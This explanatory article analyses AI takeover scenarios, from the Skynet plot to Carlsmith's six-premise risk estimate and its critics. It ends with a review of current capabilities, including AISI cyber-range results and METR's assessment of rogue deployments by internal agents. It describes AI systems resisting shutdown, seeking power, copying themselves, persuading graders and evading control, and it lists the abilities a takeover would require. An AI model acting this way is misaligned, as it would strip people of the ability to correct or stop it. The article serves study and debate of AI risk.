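# Skynet and the forecasting of AI takeover: why such scenarios are hard to assess, and how the nearness of the risk is judged

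## What is Skynet, and what do researchers mean by AI takeover?

Skynet is the fictional artificial intelligence (AI) that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films, the first of which James Cameron directed in 1984. The name has become shorthand for a real worry that people will build an AI system, lose the ability to correct it or switch it off, and find that it has more power than they do. Researchers use the term "AI takeover" for the extreme form of this, in which AI systems gain decisive power over human affairs against people's will. Nothing like this has happened, and well-informed people disagree sharply about whether it could. The films are a poor guide to that debate because the researchers' scenario leaves out much of what makes Skynet memorable.

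### The story and its parts

*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) gives the fullest account of how the war starts. A company called Cyberdyne Systems supplies computers that fly America's stealth bombers without crews, and the bombers perform perfectly. Congress then funds Skynet, a system to run the country's strategic defence. When it goes online in August 1997, "human decisions are removed from strategic defense", according to the dialogue quoted by Filmsite. Skynet learns quickly and is self-aware by the end of the month. When its operators panic and try to shut it down, it launches missiles at Russia, expecting Russia to fire back at the United States. The war kills most of the human race, and Skynet later uses robot soldiers against the survivors.

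That plot combines at least seven claims: an AI controls weapons, it becomes conscious, it resists shutdown, it outthinks people, all this happens within weeks, a single machine does it, and the machine raises an army of robots. A person can believe some of these and reject the rest. By *Terminator 3* (2003), the series has dropped the single machine, and Skynet runs as software on thousands of servers with no central core.

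Consciousness is the first part of the Skynet story that researchers discard. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) that Hollywood's theory of evil machine consciousness at the head of robot armies was "just silly". He worried instead about a machine that is extremely good at achieving something other than what people want. Such a machine picks actions by their expected effect on its objective, and it could pick the same ones with or without inner experience. Stone (2025), in *Science fiction warned AI could end humanity*, reports the same view from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. The linguist Emily Bender told Stone that she is not worried about algorithms bursting into consciousness and deciding to kill everyone. That is a fair answer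 to the film, but it does not address Russell's concern.

An AI takeover doesn't require the AI to hate people, either. The Conversation's *Terminator 2 in 3D reminds us what we've still to learn*, an assessment of the film's science, suggests that Skynet may have reacted exactly as its designers set it up to, by defending against all attacks. On that reading, Skynet treated the attempt to shut it down as another attack, and the fault lay in the objective it was given.

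*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists the kinds of work that bring real power today to whoever does them best: scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. Most of this work can be done on a computer, without robots. Carlsmith's argument also does not depend on capabilities leaping ahead overnight or on one system dominating the world, since many systems that each took some power could together produce the same result.

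Skynet's builders connect it to the missiles, which partly decides the outcome in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, names three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect how much harm it could do: how critical the systems around it are, what access it has to the outside world, and what it has permission to do. Skynet has all three to the maximum from its first day. In the researchers' scenario, an AI might start with far less and have to acquire the rest, which makes takeover harder than the film suggests.

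The researchers' scenario requires the remaining two of the seven claims, which are that the AI resists shutdown and that it is more capable than people, at least in the kinds of work that confer power.

### An argument older than the films

The worry is decades older than Cameron's film. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes a 1951 warning from Alan Turing, who was anxious about intelligent machines even if people could keep them subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, about a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Since this would include designing machines, it could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make,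 provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good still favoured building one, and the abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, explained why a machine might not be docile, using the example of a robot with the seemingly harmless purpose of playing chess. Without special precautions, Omohundro argued, it would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later explained, in logic his nine-year-old nephew could follow, that the robot would resist being turned off because it cannot play chess when it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in a 2012 paper and brought it to a wide public in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

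### The argument step by step

An AI agent is an AI model that people have set up to act over many steps using tools, for example by running code or using websites. Carlsmith's argument applies only to agents that plan using a model of the world good enough to predict what would happen if the agent had more computing power, or if someone tried to turn it off. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, plans very well, but its model of the world covers only the board, so none of its plans can concern its own power supply. Omohundro's chess robot is dangerous only if its model of the world includes the room as well as the game.

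An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. This can happen without sabotage, because developers shape modern AI systems through training and cannot fully predict the behaviour that results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways for this to go wrong. First, the training may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, AI systems that got feedback on their answers learned to persuade the people grading them, but their answers were right no more often than before. Second, a system may draw the wrong lesson from training that looked sound. Researchers taught an agent in a game to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This was harmless in a game, but a more powerful system that stayed just as capable while pursuing the wrong aim would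 be worrying.

A malfunction turns into a contest because very different goals give an agent some of the same reasons for action. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this instrumental convergence. An agent with a goal for the future has a reason to keep running until then and to stop anyone from changing the goal. More resources would usually help too. An AI whose only goal was to count the grains of sand on a beach would have these same reasons, even if it didn't value survival for its own sake.

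Other considerations might outweigh these reasons. Bostrom claims only that agents would care about their survival "to some degree", under a fairly wide range of conditions. Omohundro describes the tendencies as present "unless explicitly counteracted", and Russell has proposed a way to counteract them. The machine would be given the purpose of realising human values but left uncertain what those values are. It would then benefit from leaving the off switch alone, because a person who reaches for the switch is probably preventing a mistake.

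The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang rejects this part of the argument. He told Stone that people who expect AI to turn on humanity are attributing to it the growth-at-all-costs values of Silicon Valley founders. This objection is not decisive, because the argument relies on means and ends rather than ambition. It is stronger against the idea that an AI would gather resources without limit, since instrumental convergence gives an agent a reason to want more but little indication of when it would have enough.

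For a takeover to happen, the agent must also succeed. Carlsmith notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, whereas a capable agent with a conflicting aim would work against the people trying to contain it. He treats seeking power and succeeding as separate premises. One is that misaligned systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say more than $1 trillion worth. The next is that their power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. A person could accept the first and doubt the second, reasoning that a trillion-dollar disaster would provoke a response.

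### Loss of control, and the slow version

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system, and takeover is its extreme form. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) collected a range of definitions of loss of control and found no common one, with some about control and others about oversight. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a version on which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and stresses the difference between the two. The Skynet of the first film would count as extremely costly, since the human resistance eventually wins. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. For example, an AI system that threw power grids and financial markets into chaos might leave nobody in charge.

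People can also give control away. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) separates active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from passive loss, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops passive loss into a full alternative to Skynet, with no rebellion or coordinated bid for power. The paper argues that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and pay for labour about 60 percent. If AI takes over most work, money stops flowing mainly to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Firms that keep people in charge lose ground to their competitors. Companies that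 profit from the change use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which makes the problem harder to correct politically. Eventually, people might be unable to obtain even the resources they need to survive.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback loop in this scenario makes matters worse. The population slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real societies also notice problems, argue, organise and resist. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the question of why people would not simply stop the process, and answer that pressure on each institution spreads to the others. This explains how resistance could fail but is not evidence that it would, so Jedlička's objection seems right about likelihood. Whether the slow version counts as takeover is partly a matter of definition, but the choice affects forecasts,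 because a forecaster who includes it is estimating the chance of a larger set of outcomes.

### Possible, likely and soon

In September 2026, after AI researchers had publicly acknowledged some chance of AI killing off humanity within a decade, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explained the danger to a general audience. One of its headings, "Is doomsday possible yet?", combines the questions of whether takeover is possible at all and whether today's systems could bring it about. The likelihood of takeover is a third, separate question.

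The claim that AI takeover is possible is the easiest to argue for, but it establishes the least. For instance, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what it might ultimately want, so great intelligence would not guarantee good aims. He notes that the thesis concerns logical possibility and leaves open how easy any given combination would be to build. Someone could therefore accept it and still think takeover extremely unlikely.

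Estimating how likely a takeover is requires a probability forecast, which gives a number for a defined event and a deadline. Someone who gives takeover by 2050 a 10 percent chance thinks it is nine times more likely not to happen by then than to happen. If that person is good at forecasting, about one in ten of the events they rate at 10 percent will happen. The event must also be defined carefully. Axios points out that "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society to others, so two people who both say 10 percent may be predicting different events.

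To judge how soon a takeover could happen, forecasters usually ask when AI will reach some threshold of ability. Two common thresholds are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, and superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The lower threshold, AGI, is especially hard to define. Carlsmith notes that "human-level AI" can mean one system roughly as intelligent as a person, one that can do whatever a given person can (an average person or the best), or a state of technology in which machines do almost any task better and more cheaply than workers. These could arrive years apart. Bengio told Stone that AI's abilities develop so unevenly that there might never be a moment when it becomes AGI.

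A timeline, a forecast of when a given ability will arrive, is best stated as a probability for each year, but people normally quote a median and a range. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a median of 2035, with an 80 percent range from 2029 to 2060. The median means the forecaster sees a 50 percent chance that AGI arrives by 2035 and a 50 percent chance that it arrives later or never. It need not be the most likely year. If the range leaves equal probability on each side, as it usually does, there is a 10 percent chance that AGI arrives before 2029 and a 10 percent chance that it arrives after 2060 or never. Another forecaster could give the same median but rule out arrival as early as 2029.

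Forecasters use "median" in two ways, which causes confusion. Carlsmith cites an example of each from April 2021 on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The first, 54 percent, is the middle of the forecasters' estimates of the probability that machines would match human intelligence by 2040. The second, 2038, is the date by which they gave even odds that the first AGI would be publicly known.

A short timeline therefore does not measure danger by itself. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists timelines as one claim among several, alongside misalignment, power-seeking and permanent disempowerment. In 2021, for example, Carlsmith estimated about a 65 percent chance that the relevant systems would become feasible by 2070, and about a 5 percent chance that the full chain of events leading to catastrophe would occur by then. He later raised the second estimate to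 more than 10 percent. Dividing the original 5 percent by 65 percent gives roughly an 8 percent chance of catastrophe by 2070 if the systems do become feasible. News that AI is advancing faster than expected bears directly on the 65 percent estimate. It changes the 8 percent figure only if it is also evidence about how well people will control what they build, or how long they will have to learn to do so.

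## Why is a takeover story hard to turn into a probability?

The more detail someone adds to a takeover story, the less likely it is to come true exactly as told, yet people tend to find it more convincing. That makes a vivid story a poor basis for a forecast. Forecasters can split the story into steps and multiply their probabilities, but small differences in the estimate for each step can change the result severalfold. History is little help because there is no precedent.

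### Why detail persuades

Under the conjunction rule of probability, two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Every future in which an AI seizes a country's missiles and starts a nuclear war is also a future in which an AI seizes a country's missiles, so the longer claim can't be more likely. If each of the seven claims in the Skynet plot had a 50 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole plot would have a 1 in 128 chance, or about 0.8 percent.

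People readily break this rule. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), describes a woman called Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice as a student. Most readers of the description thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. The description resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller, and people judged probability by that resemblance.

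Motives have a similar effect. In another of their experiments, students read about Mr P., an importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and ranked what the police might conclude. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent of students ranked it as likelier than his being a drug addict. That rose to 50 percent when the option said he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, although he could have killed for many other reasons. According to Tversky and Kahneman, a motive has this effect when it is plausible but would not have come to mind unprompted. Skynet's motive for starting a war, that its operators tried to switch it off, fits this description well.

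Professional forecasters made the same error. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events, so the more detailed story got more than three times the probability. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Conjunction Fallacy* that people did not take the shorter version to mean a suspension without an invasion, because each group saw only one version. He applies the result to futurists who are admired for detailed predictions, and it applies equally to *AI 2027*,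 a recent scenario that narrates the approach of superintelligence in detail.

The error becomes less common when the question is asked differently. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of the students, 65 percent gave a higher figure for the second group. Only 25 percent did so when asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, and the share fell to 11 percent when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Considering the parts of a claim separately therefore reduces the error, which is a good argument for breaking takeover stories into steps.

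### What a film is evidence of

People also judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "-ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many with "n" as the sixth letter. The median answers were 13.4 and 4.7, although every word of the first kind is also of the second. A cause that people can picture raises their estimates in the same way. Students gave an average chance of 2.2 percent to a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. Others gave 3.1 percent to an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood.

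Almost anyone can picture a war against robots. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) reports that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time people first compare it with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. People don't believe these stories. *Terminator* viewers did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the day of the film's nuclear war. But people still ask "didn't that lead to nuclear war in The Terminator?" as if the film were a historical case.

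A story is a bad forecast even when its author knows the science, because the author has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster can spread probability over many. A novelist can't write that the hero carried a titanium sword with 30 percent probability and a crowbar with 20 percent. The author also has to choose something entertaining. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct would not be much fun to watch, though this may be far more probable than heroes beating back an army of robots. Films could therefore make a takeover seem both too likely and too easy to survive.

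It is less clear how much films shift people's estimates. Yudkowsky relies on his own conversations and on research into priming, in which a brief glimpse of a word affects later judgements, rather than on experiments with film audiences. Researchers have since failed to reproduce many well-known priming results. The earthquake experiment is better evidence, but it tested a sentence about a familiar hazard, which is quite different from a two-hour film about an unfamiliar one.

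A scenario's resemblance to a film is not evidence against it either. An observation is evidence about a hypothesis only if its probability depends on whether the hypothesis is true. Cameron could have made *The Terminator* whether or not AI was going to be dangerous, so the film's existence is almost no reason to fear AI takeover or to dismiss it as science fiction. Jules Verne published a novel about a journey to the Moon in 1865, and that was no reason to expect the Apollo programme to fail.

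The dismissal is partly reasonable, because a scenario borrowed from a film comes with no evidence. Yudkowsky measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a claim. He treats the plot of *The Matrix* as a claim that needs about 100 bits, of which the first 98 or so would only make it worth considering. The arguments about misalignment and instrumental convergence are meant to supply such evidence for takeover in general, but not for details of the Skynet story such as time travel or metal skeletons.

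### Many unlikely routes

Refuting one takeover story, even soundly, does little to show that takeover as a whole is unlikely. Suppose there are fifty routes to takeover, each with a probability of 0.1 percent, and no two can both happen. A critic could correctly call every route very improbable, but their probabilities would still add up to 5 percent. Showing that ten of the routes were impossible would only lower the total to 4 percent.

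Tversky and Kahneman warn that when people judge probability by imagining scenarios, an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as the success of a careful plan, seems more likely than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. Someone who judges takeover by imagining one story may therefore overestimate the probability of that story and underestimate the probability of takeover by any route.

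Adding up routes can also inflate the total. A forecaster who is reluctant to give any route less than 1 percent would get 50 percent from the same list. It is also very hard to tell by reflection whether routes deserve 0.1 percent or 0.01 percent each, although the total would be 5 percent in one case and 0.5 percent in the other. The sum shows only that many improbable stories can add up to a serious risk. To judge whether they do, a forecaster needs to estimate the probability of the steps that nearly all the routes share.

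### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith does this with six premises, each about the period up to 2070. His 5 percent estimate comes from multiplying their probabilities:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works (65 percent).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80 percent).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use (40 percent).
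4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65 percent).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40 percent).
6. The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be (95 percent).

Each figure assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The 40 percent for the fifth premise, for example, is the chance of full disempowerment in a world where AI systems seeking power have already caused a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying the six figures gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5 percent.

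The figures are judgements, and Carlsmith gives his reasons for them. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any circumstances. But he gives his third premise only 40 percent, because a system needs to behave well only in the circumstances it meets, and because he expects ordinary testing to expose many problems beforehand. He also expects smaller accidents to give warning before a trillion-dollar one, but he doubts that every developer would heed them, so he gives the fourth premise 65 percent. On the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than the end of human control.

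The result is very sensitive to these judgements. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises the answer from 5 to 12 percent, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8 percent. Yet hardly anyone could confidently say that the first premise deserves 65 percent rather than 75. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own premises, the answer ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and he says that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he revised his estimate to more than 10 percent, and raising each of the five premises by less than ten points would be enough to produce that change.

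Others have estimated probabilities for the same premises. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to do this. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions over months or a few years. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, gave off-the-cuff figures in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table shows the three sets of estimates.

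| Premise (each assumes the ones above it) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| Nearly all of humanity disempowered | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
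| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 69% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, thinking it likelier that dangerous systems would be feasible and that making them safe would be hard. They were much more optimistic about what would happen next, especially about whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a takeover, which they gave a 5 percent chance and he gave 40. The sixth premise also accounts for some of the gap, but it is largely a moral question about how bad such a future would be, and a good forecasting record doesn't help much in answering it. Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat in response, because he had not found their written arguments very persuasive and was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future.

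### Whether long chains push the answer down

Soares objects to the method as well as to the numbers. If a forecaster tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each step, the probabilities will tend to be near 50 percent, and multiplying them over n steps will give about 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 12.5 percent for three steps and 1.6 percent for six, whatever the subject. Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six stages and made a Trump win look very unlikely.

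A forecaster can get the chain wrong even when they know that each probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. If AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it, people would probably have learned that their safety methods were poor, their institutions slow or the systems more capable than they had thought. Each of these would also make the next step more likely. Forecasters find it hard to take full account of such evidence when it is only hypothetical. If a forecaster therefore sets each of six probabilities a fifth too low, the product will be about a quarter of what it should be.

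Carlsmith anticipated part of this objection and also worked out a version with three premises, to which he gave 65, 35 and 20 percent. The product is again about 5 percent. Soares gave the same three premises 85, 95 and 95 percent, for a total of 77 percent, compared with 69 percent for the six-premise version. Halving the number of premises raised Soares's estimate by eight points and barely changed Carlsmith's, leaving them more than 70 points apart. Carlsmith admits that this is a weak test in his own case, since he had grown used to thinking in six steps. Even so, most of the disagreement seems to be about AI rather than about how the argument is divided into steps. Soares expects AI systems to go quickly from being able to do a trillion dollars of damage to being able to kill everyone, so there may be no warning. Carlsmith expects people to have years to learn from working with weaker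 systems.

The superforecasters' overall estimate for all six premises was 1 percent, five times the product of their separate answers. The multiple-stage fallacy could produce this gap, but it may simply result from using medians, because the median of a group's final answers need not equal the product of its medians at each step.

Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate Yudkowsky had cited as an egregious example of the fallacy, defends the method. He had estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replies that he estimated each step's probability assuming the earlier steps had happened, saw no significant alternative route and had hoped for a high answer. He grants that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps vividly enough, and counts this as a reason to take such predictions less seriously.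 But he points out that businesses routinely break the path from first contact to sale into steps, and do much better than if they guessed the overall rate. This is a good defence of the method in general, but it gives less support to any estimate of takeover, because a business can measure each step and soon discovers its mistakes.

Whether a forecaster treats survival or catastrophe as the outcome that requires several things to happen can matter more than how many things are on the list. Soares illustrates this by supposing that humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the technical problem turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers address it seriously and competently. Someone who gave these conditions 50, 75 and 60 percent would put survival at 22.5 percent and catastrophe at 77.5 percent. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne,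 instead describes four ways to survive, any one of which is enough. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity could ban the research, powerful AI systems could have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable the ones that do. If each has a 50 percent chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance of catastrophe is one in sixteen, or about 6 percent. The two results are far apart even though the individual probabilities in both examples are moderate.

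Cappelen and colleagues intend their list to shift the burden of proof to people who dismiss the risk, who would have to say which way of surviving they expect and why. They argue that ruling out any significant risk would take unreasonable confidence in these survival stories. How much confidence it would take depends on what counts as significant. An optimist who gave each of the four stories a 68 percent chance would put the risk at about 1 percent without being certain of any of them. But the estimate covers a few thousand years, so a ban on research, for instance, would have to last that long.

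Carlsmith replies to Soares that some claims do need many separate things to happen. If someone predicts that a person will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, it is right to multiply the probabilities. The forecaster has to find out how many separate things a claim requires. Carlsmith thinks his later premises exclude few routes to catastrophe, because almost any story of AI catastrophe includes enormous damage and the loss of human power. Checking what each claim requires seems a better guide than a general rule against long chains, though it leaves a lot to judgement.

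### Whether the premises are too high

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the opposite criticism, that the danger looks larger than the evidence warrants. His series *Exaggerating the risks* includes Carlsmith's report among the places where leading estimates appear exaggerated. One of his main objections is to the step from instrumental convergence to catastrophe. Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents with a wide variety of goals would seek power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to these theorems and argues that they don't establish what the case for existential risk needs, which is that agents would seek power to the point of disempowering humanity. That is much more than a preference for having more options. Omohundro's chess-playing robot has a reason to stay switched on, but staying switched on falls far short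 of taking over the electricity company or the country.

If Thorstad is right, Carlsmith's estimate could change a lot, because the third, fourth and fifth premises all depend on how strongly AI systems would tend to seek power. Halving the probabilities of those three alone reduces the estimate from 5 percent to 0.6 percent. Soares complains about the same link between steps, but working in the other direction. The probabilities of several premises should rise together if the theory of power-seeking is sound and fall together if it is mistaken.

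A defender can reply that a failed proof doesn't make a claim false, and that Carlsmith never treated the claim as proven. He gave the third premise a probability of only 40 percent. He also shares some of the sceptics' unease, writing that his scenario feels like one very specific way the future could go, that visions of this type are usually wrong, and that he mostly discusses it with people who already worry about it. He tried to allow for this in his numbers but had no systematic way to do so. He would also raise his estimate by a percentage point or two to cover catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

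### The missing base rate

Forecasters normally start with a base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before. An insurer, for example, can estimate a driver's chance of a crash from how often similar drivers have crashed. AI takeover has no past cases or past opportunities to count, so forecasters have to use the rate for something similar, and their choice largely determines the estimate.

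The probability depends heavily on which past cases a forecaster counts, as a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows. If something has happened s times in n opportunities, the rule puts the chance of its happening next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2), which avoids giving zero to everything that has never happened. A forecaster who treats AI as a new technology might count 100 major technologies, none of which has disempowered humanity, and get 1 in 102, or about 1 percent. Another might look at human extinction. Our species has lasted about 300,000 years, or 6,000 periods of fifty years, so the rule gives about 0.02 percent for the next fifty years. A third might treat AI as a more capable species and count the seven other living species of great ape, whose survival now depends heavily on human decisions. Seven cases out of seven give 8/9, or 89 percent.

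None of these comparisons is very good. Past technologies did not make plans or resist correction. For nearly all of those 300,000 years, humans had no technology that could have killed them all. The ape comparison is weaker than seven out of seven suggests, since our species is responsible for every case. Carlsmith adds that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, so greater intelligence is not always enough. More importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will have a good deal of control over how they build AI. The ape comparison also assumes that the more capable species already exists, so it addresses a slightly different question from the others.

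Averaging the comparisons doesn't remove the problem. A forecaster who gives 90 percent weight to the technology comparison and 10 percent to the apes will arrive at an estimate of almost 10 percent, and about nine-tenths of that will come from the ape comparison, which the forecaster thinks is probably wrong. Reducing the weight on the apes to 1 percent lowers the estimate to about 2 percent. People who agree that AI is probably just another technology can therefore still give estimates that differ fivefold, depending on how sure they are.

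The same difficulty arises within Carlsmith's premises, most clearly over whether people would respond to an early disaster in time. He points to nuclear power, which countries such as the United States cut back after high-profile accidents, and to human cloning, which societies have largely avoided. Soares points instead to the coronavirus pandemic, which he calls a $10 trillion warning about biological risks, and predicts that governments won't even ban the research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but thought a rogue AI that killed 50 million people would provoke a far stronger reaction. Soares agreed that it might, but thought an AI was unlikely to fall in the narrow range where it could do that much harm and no more.

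## How close are current systems to being able to take over?

No AI system that outside researchers have examined seems able to take over today. The best systems can break into well-defended computer networks, and they have organised themselves into groups of hundreds. But they have not shown that they could keep operating for long against people trying to stop them, and they have little power over the physical world. Some of these abilities improved so quickly in 2026 that expert judgements from February were out of date by December.

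### What a takeover would require

An AI system that escaped human control would face people who own the computers, the power stations and the weapons. To prevail, it would need most of these abilities:

1. It works towards an aim for months or years without help, noticing and correcting its own mistakes.
2. It breaks into computer systems that people have tried to protect.
3. It copies itself to other machines and pays for its own computing, or steals it.
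4. It acts together with other AI agents, including copies of itself.
5. It keeps operating while people try to find it and shut it down.
6. It gains power in the physical world, through machines, weapons or people who do what it wants.

People could supply some of these abilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people could also lose control because someone deliberately releases a highly autonomous system. If a company already runs thousands of copies of a model, the model doesn't need to copy itself, at least at first. The fifth ability is harder to do without, because a system that people can switch off in an afternoon has little time to use the other five.

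### Long tasks and breaking into networks

In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage cyberattacks without human help. TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans* attributes this judgement to agents running irrelevant commands, losing track of where they were in an attack and failing to recover from simple errors. Any of these failures would also ruin a takeover attempt.

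On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, by Mathur, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 attempts, although AISI had not planted a way in. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models received only an objective, and they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools.

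An agent with the weaknesses described in February could not have done this. The result surprised AISI, which had spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Twelve successes out of twelve rule out a fluke but don't establish perfect reliability, since a model that succeeded only four times in five would still get twelve in a row about 7 percent of the time.

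The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally block requests for help with hacking. The network had automated protection but no human or AI security team to notice and respond to an attack. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, though they still had no passwords. AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations depend on.

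Zero Energy tested whether a model could get past security measures without a security team defending against it. This is the test's most important limitation for judging takeover risk, because a model attempting a takeover would also face human defenders. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but he warned against treating it as proof that a model could evade a capable security team or reliably break into any hardened organisation. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, found similarly large gains in tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

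### METR's assessment of rogue deployments

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, has come closest to asking directly whether current systems could escape control. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An escape would be most worrying there because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, often to write company software. METR asked whether these agents could start a rogue deployment, which is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

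Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts, and to private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means covers the harmful actions that agents could take, motive covers whether they might attempt them, and opportunity covers whether an attempt could succeed given the company's safeguards. Separating the three is useful because one can change without affecting the others. Better security, for example, reduces opportunity but leaves the models as capable as before.

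METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments in February and March 2026. They lacked the means to make these deployments highly robust, so a company that looked hard for one could probably have ended it. METR expected possible rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, because capabilities were advancing so fast.

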